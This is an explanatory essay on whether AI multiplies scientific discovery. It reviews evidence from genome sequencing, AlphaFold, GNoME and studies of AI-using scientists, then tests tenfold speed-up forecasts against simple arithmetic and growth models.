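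The network has not yet outperformed the method it learned from. When Hur and colleagues simulated its choices on past nights outside its training data, its exposures were worth 6.9% less on average (± 3.4 percentage points) than those in the original schedule. The difference was close to zero early in the night and grew to about 13% by the end. The network tended to choose short telescope movements, so it may have kept observing the same region of sky as that region sank towards the horizon, where light passes through more air.

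The University of Chicago quotes Drlica-Wagner as calling the system's performance comparable to a human's. But the original schedules came from conventional software that experts had designed, so the baseline already included automatic scheduling. The demonstration shows that a learned scheduler can safely run a major telescope for half a night in good weather, but not yet that it can produce more data.

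The next step is to train the network on the results of its own choices, so it can improve on past schedules instead of copying them. A 10% gain in t_eff is equivalent to about 10% more observing time. In the earlier example, that would increase the number of follow-up slots from 600 to 660 and, at 30% purity, the number of confirmed objects from 180 to 198.

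## Check whether more output brings more knowledge

A field can confirm more objects every year without understanding them any better. Large AI searches in astronomy are too recent to show how often that happens, but biology and materials science have longer records. The three cases below offer some evidence of what followed when one research step became hundreds or thousands of times cheaper or more productive.

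### Cheap genomes and new drugs

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked what this cost at the centres it funds. Its figures, as given in DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*, show the cost per human genome falling from more than $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022. That is a 180,000-fold fall, or a halving about every 14 months on average. The steepest fall began in January 2008, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines.

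The price has since fallen more slowly. Illumina (2025), the leading maker of sequencing machines, puts it at around $20,000 in 2010, $1,000 in 2015 and $200 in 2025. It halved about every 14 months from 2010 to 2015, but took more than four years to halve from 2015 to 2025. In February 2026 a competitor, Element Biosciences, announced a machine that can sequence a genome for $100, according to Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026).

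Many people hoped that cheap genome sequencing would lead to new medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to its *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* gives 50, 37, 55 and 50 for 2021 to 2024. These five years average about 48, a quarter above the average of 38 that the FDA reports for the years since 2007. In 1996, before anyone had sequenced a human genome, the agency approved 53, although it has since changed which products it counts.

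Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), so some of the benefit may not have appeared yet. But most of the drugs approved in 2025 would then have been started between 2010 and 2015, when sequencing a genome already cost thousands of times less than in 2001. If drug approvals rose in anything like the same proportion as the cost fell, the rise should be visible by now.

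Drug research did even worse for a long time. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of drugs per dollar of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. People call this Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) with "Moore" spelled backwards. Later analyses found that the decline stopped around 2010. Cheap sequencing may have helped stop it, but companies also worked more on rare diseases, and half of the drugs approved in 2025 had a special designation for these. We can't separate the effects of the two from the yearly totals.

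NHGRI's cost per genome also leaves out assembling the sequence, finding the variants in it and interpreting them. Even a complete sequence doesn't show what a protein does in the body, or whether blocking it would help a patient. Scientists had identified essentially all human protein sequences by 2003. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that up to 4,500 proteins could respond to drugs and that approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Much of the research still concentrates on proteins that scientists knew about before they mapped the genome.

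### AlphaFold and protein structures

Sequencing also created a new backlog in working out proteins' three-dimensional structures, which largely determine what the proteins can do. Public databases now hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences, but scientists have found the structures of less than 0.1% of these proteins by experiment. Finding one structure this way can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

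AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. In a regular competition for structure prediction programs, a score of 90 is considered as accurate as an experiment. Winners rarely scored above 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) extrapolates the progress made on the most complex proteins between 1994 and 2016 and finds that, at that rate, this accuracy would have arrived in the 2070s.

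DeepMind and its partners released 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million by July 2022. Laboratories had determined about 130,000 different structures in the previous five decades, so the number of available structures grew about 1,500-fold in a year.

Hill and Stein found almost no change in the rate at which scientists deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, from 2017 to early 2024. Laboratories neither stopped doing the experiments after AlphaFold's release nor did far more of them. They were not just finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. The leading journals also kept publishing such structures at about the same rate.

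Laboratories have good reasons to keep determining protein structures by experiment. About one in ten of the protein parts that AlphaFold places with very high confidence is in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule binds to it. Hill and Stein also suggest that some scientists may keep doing experiments because that is what they are trained to do.

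This record could look flat even if AlphaFold 2 made its users much more productive. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on the tool submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than comparable researchers who did not. But papers that cite AlphaFold 2 accounted for only 20.5% of the new structures in 2024, according to *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026). If the tool raised those users' output by 47%, they would have made about 14 of every 100 structures without it, instead of about 20. The field's total would then be only about 7% higher because of AlphaFold, which would be easy to miss in counts that vary from quarter to quarter. The difference between users and non-users may also have arisen because the most productive laboratories adopted the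 tool first.

The clearest change is in which proteins scientists study. To turn X-ray measurements into a structure, they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Unfamiliar proteins often had no such match, but AlphaFold can now supply a predicted structure to start from. Hill and Stein report that by early 2024, scientists used an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures they solved this way that had no close experimental relative. Sun and colleagues found that the share of structures from new protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out.

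Hill and Stein then looked at basic research that uses protein structures. They compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021, for which AlphaFold added little, with proteins that had none. If research on the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any difference in growth after 2021 is AlphaFold's effect. Research on the proteins without a structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the others, and this relative increase reached 35% to 40% by 2024.

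This measures a shift in which proteins scientists study and may overstate the growth in research. Suppose each group had 100 papers a year. A 20% relative rise could mean that the second group rose to 120 while the first stayed at 100, or that the second rose to 109 while the first fell to 91. In the latter case, scientists still write 200 papers in total, but more of them are about the second group. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. *Folding Knowledge* finds that publication counts more than doubled for proteins with greater AlphaFold coverage, relative to earlier years.

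Some of the research would have been hard to do without the predictions. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to understand how zebrafish eggs recognise sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for Tmem81, a protein nobody had linked to reproduction, led her group to suspect that it was one of three sperm proteins that work together. The group tested the idea with further experiments and published the result in 2024.

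Early drug research shows no similar rise. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, and found no significant shift by 2024 towards proteins that had lacked a known structure. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. But it fits the history of sequencing, where each solved problem exposed another. Before anyone designs a drug for a protein, biologists have to establish what it does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals.

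### Predicted crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals could exist. It estimates the energy of each proposed arrangement of atoms. A slower physics calculation then checks the promising ones, and the network is trained on the results. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds has a lower energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Amil Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million new structures, including about 380,000 that were the most stable.

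Generous and colleagues compare this with an earlier pace of about 2,500 new stable compounds a year, at which nearly 400,000 would have taken 160 years. The comparison shows how much faster the calculation has become. It is weaker evidence of new materials, because the predictions are candidates. Merchant and colleagues counted 736 that other laboratories had already made independently, about 0.2% of the 380,000.

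Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists in California, reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. They also objected to calling the predicted compounds "materials", because they think the word implies a use.

The calculations also give every atom a fixed place, but in many real crystals two elements share the same places at random. A program can therefore list several ordered versions of one known, disordered compound as new discoveries. In 2023, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because of this disorder problem.

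Chemists may still save time by starting from such a list. Its value depends on how many entries are worth making, and someone has to make a representative sample of the entries to find out.

| Step that improved | Change in that step | What followed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing a human genome | 180,000 times cheaper, 2001–2022 | Novel US drugs per year | 2021–2025 average a quarter above the average since 2007 |
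| Finding protein structures | About 1,500 times as many available by July 2022 | Experimental structures per year | Almost none by early 2024 |
| Finding protein structures | The same | Basic research on proteins that had no structure | 35–40% more by 2024, relative to other proteins |
| Finding protein structures | The same | Early drug tests on those proteins | No clear change by 2024 |
| Predicting stable crystals | About 160 years' worth at the earlier pace, 2023 | Predicted crystals that laboratories had made | 736 by 2023 |

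These cases don't justify multiplying a field's final discoveries by the improvement in one step. They also don't justify concluding that the improvement was worthless, because the AlphaFold studies found a change when they looked at the research closest to the new predictions.

### What scientists who use AI publish

Other studies follow scientists instead of one tool. The largest is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to classify 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, by whether their titles and abstracts showed that they applied AI. The model identified 310,957 that did, or 0.75%.

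Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who did not. Teams that used AI were smaller, mainly because they included fewer junior scientists.

Scientists who publish more have more chances to publish a paper that uses AI, so the threefold difference doesn't measure how much AI speeds them up. Suppose AI has no effect on output, 1,000 scientists write two papers each, another 1,000 write 20 each, and every paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI. About 15 scientists in the first group and 140 in the second will write at least one AI paper. If those scientists count as AI users, they will average about 18 papers and everyone else about 10, so users will look almost 1.8 times as productive.

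Hao and colleagues tried to reduce such problems by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. AI users may still have more money, better data or more ambition, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. Some of the supposed non-users probably also use AI without mentioning it in an abstract. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from word frequencies that language models had altered up to 22% of text in computer science papers by September 2024.

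The second main finding is that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues had a program turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of papers, they calculated

knowledge extent = greatest distance from the centre of the batch to any paper in it

The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests many people respond to one popular result without building on one another's work. Data availability seemed to explain much of the pattern, since AI research is concentrated where data are plentiful.

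The 4.63% difference between AI papers and other papers is small. It doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed, because most scientists could have carried on as before. The concern is that science could narrow if AI papers become the majority.

AlphaFold had the opposite effect, since it led scientists towards neglected proteins. Sun and colleagues offer an explanation that would cover both results. In their model, a tool's information gain at a distance z from existing knowledge is

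r(z) = chance of success with the tool / chance of success without it

If r is larger for unfamiliar subjects, the tool encourages scientists to study them. Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 80% to 88% for a familiar protein and from 20% to 40% for an unfamiliar one. The familiar protein is still the safer choice, but the unfamiliar one has gained far more, so more scientists will think it worth trying. A tool that helps most where there are already many examples encourages scientists to stay with familiar subjects. A classifier trained on thousands of ordinary supernovae probably has this effect.

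### Language models and the number of papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues used a better method for measuring output in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025). They checked 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review, for signs that a language model had helped to write them. For each scientist who adopted a language model, they then compared output before and after adoption with that of similar scientists who had not adopted one.

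Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. Particle.news' *LLMs Boost Research Output but Undercut Acceptance Rates, Science Study Finds* gives increases of about 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences). The largest gains went to authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time.

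Comparing people with their own past removes lasting differences in talent or funding, but not differences in timing. A scientist with three finished projects to write up has more reason than usual to try a language model, and would have published more that year anyway.

The quality of the extra papers is also in doubt. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with a language model, the more complex manuscripts were less likely to get into a journal. If adopters post 36% more preprints but the share that journals accept falls from 50% to 40%, accepted papers rise by only about 9%, while reviewers have 36% more manuscripts to read.

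Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that AlphaFold's users submitted almost 50% more structures but published only 2.5% more papers. A forecaster who looked only at papers would have missed most of that increase. With language models, relying on preprint counts would probably overstate the gain in knowledge.

### A study that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to show that AI caused scientists to produce more. It described a company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in a random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. Prominent economists praised the paper, and the news media covered it widely.

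In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to remove the paper. The numbers can't be used in a forecast, even as a rough guide. The case also shows why a forecaster should check who has seen the data behind a result. A random order of adoption would be excellent evidence, but outsiders had no way to confirm from the paper that the order was random.

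### Five hundred times as many papers

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that producing research and making progress are different things. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling about every 13 years. They say progress stayed constant or slowed by any available measure. They call this the production-progress paradox and think AI will probably make it worse.

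Part of their explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers. When too many appear, scientists fall back on the ones everybody already cites, and unusual ideas are less likely to get noticed. Universities also reward researchers for publishing more papers, which encourages safe projects. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth.

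They also expect AI to introduce errors. Even before language models became common, mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A reviewer rarely checks a paper's code, so such mistakes can last for years. They accept that AI could also help to find errors, if journals and funders reward people for finding them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could improve the predictions of a wrong theory for so long that nobody looks for a better one. They give the example of Earth-centred models of the universe, which predicted the planets' positions well because astronomers kept adding small circles called epicycles whenever a prediction failed. A Sun-centred model was no more accurate at first, but it was far simpler.

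Their evidence of a slowdown is weaker than the count of papers, as they partly admit. In one survey they cite, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. But the survey leaves out the last 40 years and covers only the few top discoveries that the prize can recognise in each period. They also note that the share of prizewinning work published in the preceding 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. That could mean there are fewer great discoveries, or that there are more, since a prize has at most three winners a year and a surplus of good work would lengthen the wait.

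Even if progress has been constant, overproduction may not be the reason. Rescher's logarithmic law predicts the same pattern without anybody doing anything wrong.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have measured the same problem by comparing results with the number of people who work on them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used the formula

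growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises tenfold, research productivity has fallen tenfold. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" documents such falls in computer chips, farming and medicine. For example, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

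A common explanation for the slowdown is that a field needs more effort as it advances, either because discoveries get harder to make, as Arbesman argues, or because new scientists have more to learn before they can contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor find the idea that discoveries get harder unconvincing as a general explanation, because better tools make harder problems accessible and new fields such as genetics and computer science provide easy ones. They think it can at best explain part of the slowdown within a field.

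The result also depends on the measure. Bloom and colleagues measure proportional growth, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. At one doubling every two years, the number on a chip grows about three-million-fold in 43 years. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds about 165,000 times as many transistors per year as before, but contributes one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Economists have good reasons to care about growth rates, but for a catalogue of planets, the number found per astronomer may be a more natural measure. That number could rise even while research productivity in the economists' sense falls.

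The economists' approach also suggests how AI might help. In a book chapter that is also called *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) use the same measure and divide it into four factors:

scientific productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

Each word stands for how productive scientists are at that stage. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in any one would raise the total tenfold if the others stayed the same. The record of sequencing and AlphaFold suggests that the others don't stay the same, because the next stage becomes the bottleneck. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this and expect human judgment to remain important.

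### The dispute over disruptive papers

A paper counts as disruptive if it makes people stop citing the work that came before it. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied this idea to 45 million papers in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). Their index can be written as

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4, out of a maximum of 1. The average D fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

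Critics replied that papers now have longer reference lists, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of the same works. In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues found a more basic problem. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, B and R are both zero and D is automatically 1. Such gaps are much more common for old papers.

Suppose every paper should score 0.05, but 20% of old papers and 2% of recent ones have no recorded references and are scored 1 instead. The old papers will average 0.24 and the recent ones 0.07, a fall of about 70% caused entirely by missing records. In the real data, Holst and colleagues reported that the decline disappeared when they removed papers with no recorded references. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they adjust for those papers.

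The index can also misclassify individual papers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it doesn't classify AlphaFold as disruptive. Until the two sides agree on the data, the falling average is poor evidence for how fast science is progressing, and a future rise in the index wouldn't prove that AI has reversed the trend.

### Understanding when machines do the analysis

Astronomers are also debating what they would still understand if machines did most of the analysis. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, draw on a December 2025 workshop of astronomers, philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists. They accept that AI can reduce months of statistical work to days. But they think a lack of new observations limits discovery in astronomy more than slow analysis does, and that researchers who celebrate an AI for rediscovering Newton's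 laws have an outdated picture of the field.

Ting and colleagues use galaxies as their main example. Astronomers know the basic forces that shape a galaxy and can simulate galaxies that look very much like real ones. To understand galaxies, they also need to know which features matter, how one stage led to another and why galaxies turned out so differently. Ting and colleagues describe understanding as three connected abilities: describing a system's features, explaining them so that others can reconstruct them in their own minds, and, where possible, controlling the system. On this view, a network that correctly predicted every galaxy's mass would add little understanding if nobody could explain what it had learned.

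Ting and colleagues also distinguish solving problems from finding them. Language models do well on tasks with a clear goal and test of success. Breakthroughs more often start when somebody notices that an observation doesn't fit, and Ting and colleagues say that experienced researchers still find AI weak at this. White's agents showed this weakness when they adopted a wrong reference value because somebody had given it to them. However, this part of the argument depends on what models could do in early 2026, and models have been improving quickly.

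A more lasting concern is how scientists choose what to work on. The philosopher C. S. Peirce observed that there are always far more hypotheses than anyone has the resources to test, so the resources each test requires strongly influence which hypotheses people pursue. AI changes those requirements. Astronomers may take up questions that used to need too much labour, or they may drift towards whatever AI makes easy without deciding that it is important. If they hand over the routine work, they may also lose the experience that helps them recognise a good problem.

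Ting and colleagues don't conclude that astronomers should avoid models they can't fully explain. Twenty years ago, some astronomers said that people who relied on computer simulations weren't doing real theory, because understanding required equations that a person could solve. Most now accept simulations as long as somebody keeps checking them against observations. AI models could gain acceptance in the same way, once astronomers work out which questions the models answer reliably and how to test the answers.

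## Judge forecasts of a tenfold or faster speed-up

In several well-known forecasts, AI makes research at least ten times faster within about a decade. No measured effect on confirmed discoveries has come close to that. But these are forecasts about future systems that could do nearly all of a researcher's work, so past results can't settle whether the forecasts are right. Readers can still check the arithmetic behind each one and write down what would prove it wrong.

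### Decades of biology in five to ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct experiments through a computer, and can run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

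His argument rests on a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing and cheap genome sequencing, that gave biologists new ways to measure or alter living things. He estimates that biologists make about one a year and that these drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks having many more talented researchers could raise this rate tenfold. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than long experiments. Some could also have come much sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work in parallel.

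The forecast follows from simple arithmetic. Ten major discoveries a year for 5 to 10 years makes 50 to 100, which would take 50 to 100 years at the present rate. However, this covers only the progress that major discoveries drive. If they account for half of it and the other half continues at its old pace, the overall speed-up is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, which is barely within the forecast range. A tenfold speed-up requires the rest of biology and medicine to accelerate too, and Amodei believes that progress in the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries. Sequencing, which is on his list, is a discouraging precedent because it became vastly cheaper without a comparable rise in new drugs.

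The evidence is better for the discoveries themselves. Krauss also found that the inventors of the most productive research tools usually spent very little, which fits the idea that talent was scarcer than money. But both arguments start from successes, so adding more talent could help much less than it seems.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He expects some delay in each project to be unavoidable but thinks a field could run far more projects at once. That would take many more laboratories and trial volunteers, unless better disease models reduce the number of experiments needed, which he considers possible. He also blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, since it takes a huge study to detect a small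 benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the first mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months.

The essay lists outcomes that people can check later, including the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. Cancer is the easiest to score. Amodei says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which puts humanity on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and that a reduction of 95% or more seems possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take 148 years. Reaching 95% in ten years would take a speed-up of about 15 times rather than ten, with death rates dropping by 26% every year.

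The dates have moved slightly. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for another year or two. His forecast period would then begin in 2027 or 2028 and end between 2032 and 2038. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that in September, after Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes, Amodei repeated his forecast of five to ten years. His argument depends on discoveries of this kind, but the forecast requires about ten a year, and this would be one if it holds up.

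The boldest version came in November, in a video for investors considering buying Anthropic's shares. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. The letter from Anthropic's founders is more cautious and says AI could bring cures "within reach". Anyone scoring the forecast should record which wording they used, because cures could be within reach while cancer still kills millions of people a year. The letter also says AI can cut the time to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes. That saving is real, but it shortens only one step in a process that takes years.

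### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To show how fast that is, they imagine the past century compressed into ten years, with the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and people walking on the Moon in mid-1929.

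Their argument is based on how fast the supply of cognitive work is growing. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. A newsletter summary, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, puts AI's growth at more than twentyfold a year, an increase of at least 1,900%. AI's share of the work stays negligible for a long time and then quickly grows to most of the total. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of work a year and AI supplies 0.1. If AI's contribution grows twentyfold each year and the human contribution stays the same, the total rises to 102 after one year, 140 after two and 900 after three.

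The objection that ideas get harder to find, so that more thinking brings less than proportional progress, is weaker than it looks. Under Rescher's logarithmic law, the number of first-rate results per year is proportional to the growth rate of total output. Raising that number tenfold would require output to grow by 63% a year instead of 5%. Output would then increase 130-fold over ten years, and growth of twentyfold a year would produce the same increase in less than two years. According to the announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, once AI can replace human researchers, the conclusion holds even if computing power stops growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development.

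The argument is weaker on research inputs other than thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will speed up most in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. They give drug development as an example of a slower field, so even people who expect a century of progress in a decade disagree with Amodei about how much of it medicine will get. Amodei uses particle physics as his example of a field with plenty of clever theories and too little data to choose between them, and much of astronomy is in the same position.

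### When people and institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They criticise AI executives for ignoring this limit when they predict a century of progress in a few years.

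Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs faster, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Unlike many sceptics, Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. This puts them closer to Amodei than their criticism suggests, since he also hopes to make trials faster. But he expects powerful AI to find ways around such obstacles over time, whereas they expect the obstacles to remain until people reform institutions.

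Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in many areas, largely for safety reasons. This fits medicine better than astronomy, where a mistaken planet candidate harms nobody and researchers can try new software without waiting for a regulator. Saad and Ting estimate that nearly nine in ten astronomy papers showed traces of a language model within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release.

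Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Reviewers often reject human papers too, and better models could overturn these first results. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, which will give forecasters more useful evidence than any single result.

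| Forecast | What it predicts | By when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI, so 2032 to 2038 on his latest dates | Ten years after powerful AI arrives, cancer death rates are still falling by about 2% a year |
| Amodei, November 2026, in Constantin | Four major diseases become "relics of the past" | Before November 2036 | Any of the four is still common |
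| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress | Within ten years of AI replacing human researchers, possibly starting before 2030 | AI does most research for several years and new technologies arrive at the old rate |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Society changes at the pace of people and organisations | No date | Death rates plunge soon after a leap in AI, with trials and hospitals run as before |

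The slower view is the hardest to prove wrong because it gives no date or number. It also concerns changes in society, so it could be right even if the number of scientific discoveries rises tenfold. Two of the steep forecasts are hard to test because the period they cover begins at an event that people can argue about. If progress is disappointing, their supporters can say that the AI wasn't yet powerful enough. To prevent that, a forecaster should choose a test for the starting date now, such as the first year in which AI agents complete 90% of a fixed set of month-long research projects.

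### AI as a guide to what to try

Economists have tried to judge which of these views is more plausible by modelling research. Agrawal and colleagues treat it as a search through a huge number of possible combinations, most of them useless. For example, a chemist looking for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein has far too many candidates to test, so success depends on choosing good ones. AI helps by predicting which are worth trying.

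In their model, the chance that a search succeeds is

P = 1 − e^(−hJ)

J is the number of possibilities the team can try, and h is the chance that any one of them works. They use this formula for combinations of existing ideas, but it applies equally well to experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 molecules, and one molecule in a thousand works. Its chance of finding at least one that works is 9.5%. If AI picks molecules that are ten times as likely to work, the chance rises to 63%, which is 6.6 times as high. Another tenfold improvement raises it to nearly 100%, which is only 1.6 times as high again.

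Agrawal and colleagues simplify the formula by assuming that success is rare, which makes the chance of success grow in direct proportion to the quality of the guidance. This proportionality no longer holds when success is common. AI guidance can multiply output many times in a field where nearly every search fails, but where half of searches already succeed, it can at most double the success rate. Better guidance can still save money there by reducing the number of tests.

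They also assume that human judgment will remain hard for AI to replace for about ten years. One of their examples is a study by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan of how judges decide whom to detain before trial. An algorithm altered photographs of defendants' faces to make release more likely. People then compared the original and altered photographs and named the differences, such as how well-groomed the person looked, which turned the pattern the algorithm had found into a testable hypothesis. A language model might be able to do that step now, so this assumption may not last the decade.

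Agrawal and colleagues would call AI transformational if it doubled long-term economic growth from 2% to 4% a year. The steep forecasts imply much faster growth. A century of 2% growth makes an economy 7.2 times as large, and fitting that into ten years takes growth of 22% a year. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this figure, which sceptics sometimes cite against the steep forecasts, leaves out AI's effects on science because Acemoglu thought large ones unlikely within that time.

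### Growth held back by the weakest tasks

Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of the separate stages of research, which implies that a large enough gain at one stage can make up for no progress at another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explore the case in which it can't. Farming became vastly more productive in the twentieth century, but people can eat only so much, so its share of the economy shrank and other work came to determine how fast the economy grew. Similarly, if machines do most research tasks very cheaply, the remaining tasks determine the pace. If machines can do every task, including the production of new ideas, the model allows explosive growth.

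A simplified version of the model gives

speed-up = [(1 − p) + p × s^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ) / σ

As in Amdahl's law, p is the share of the work that AI takes over and s is how much better AI makes it. The new quantity, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ is 0.5, k equals 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The table assumes AI takes over 80% of the work.

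| How easily tasks replace each other (σ) | AI 10 times better | AI 100 times better | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 6.3 | 40 | No limit |
| 0.67 | 4.9 | 13 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With the same AI doing the same share of the work, the speed-up can range from less than twofold to 40-fold, depending on how far more analysis can make up for less observation. Software that classifies a common supernova from ordinary images is near the high end, because it saves the telescope time needed to take a spectrum. The 12-year orbit of a planet is near the low end, because astronomers have to wait for the planet to move however much analysis they do.

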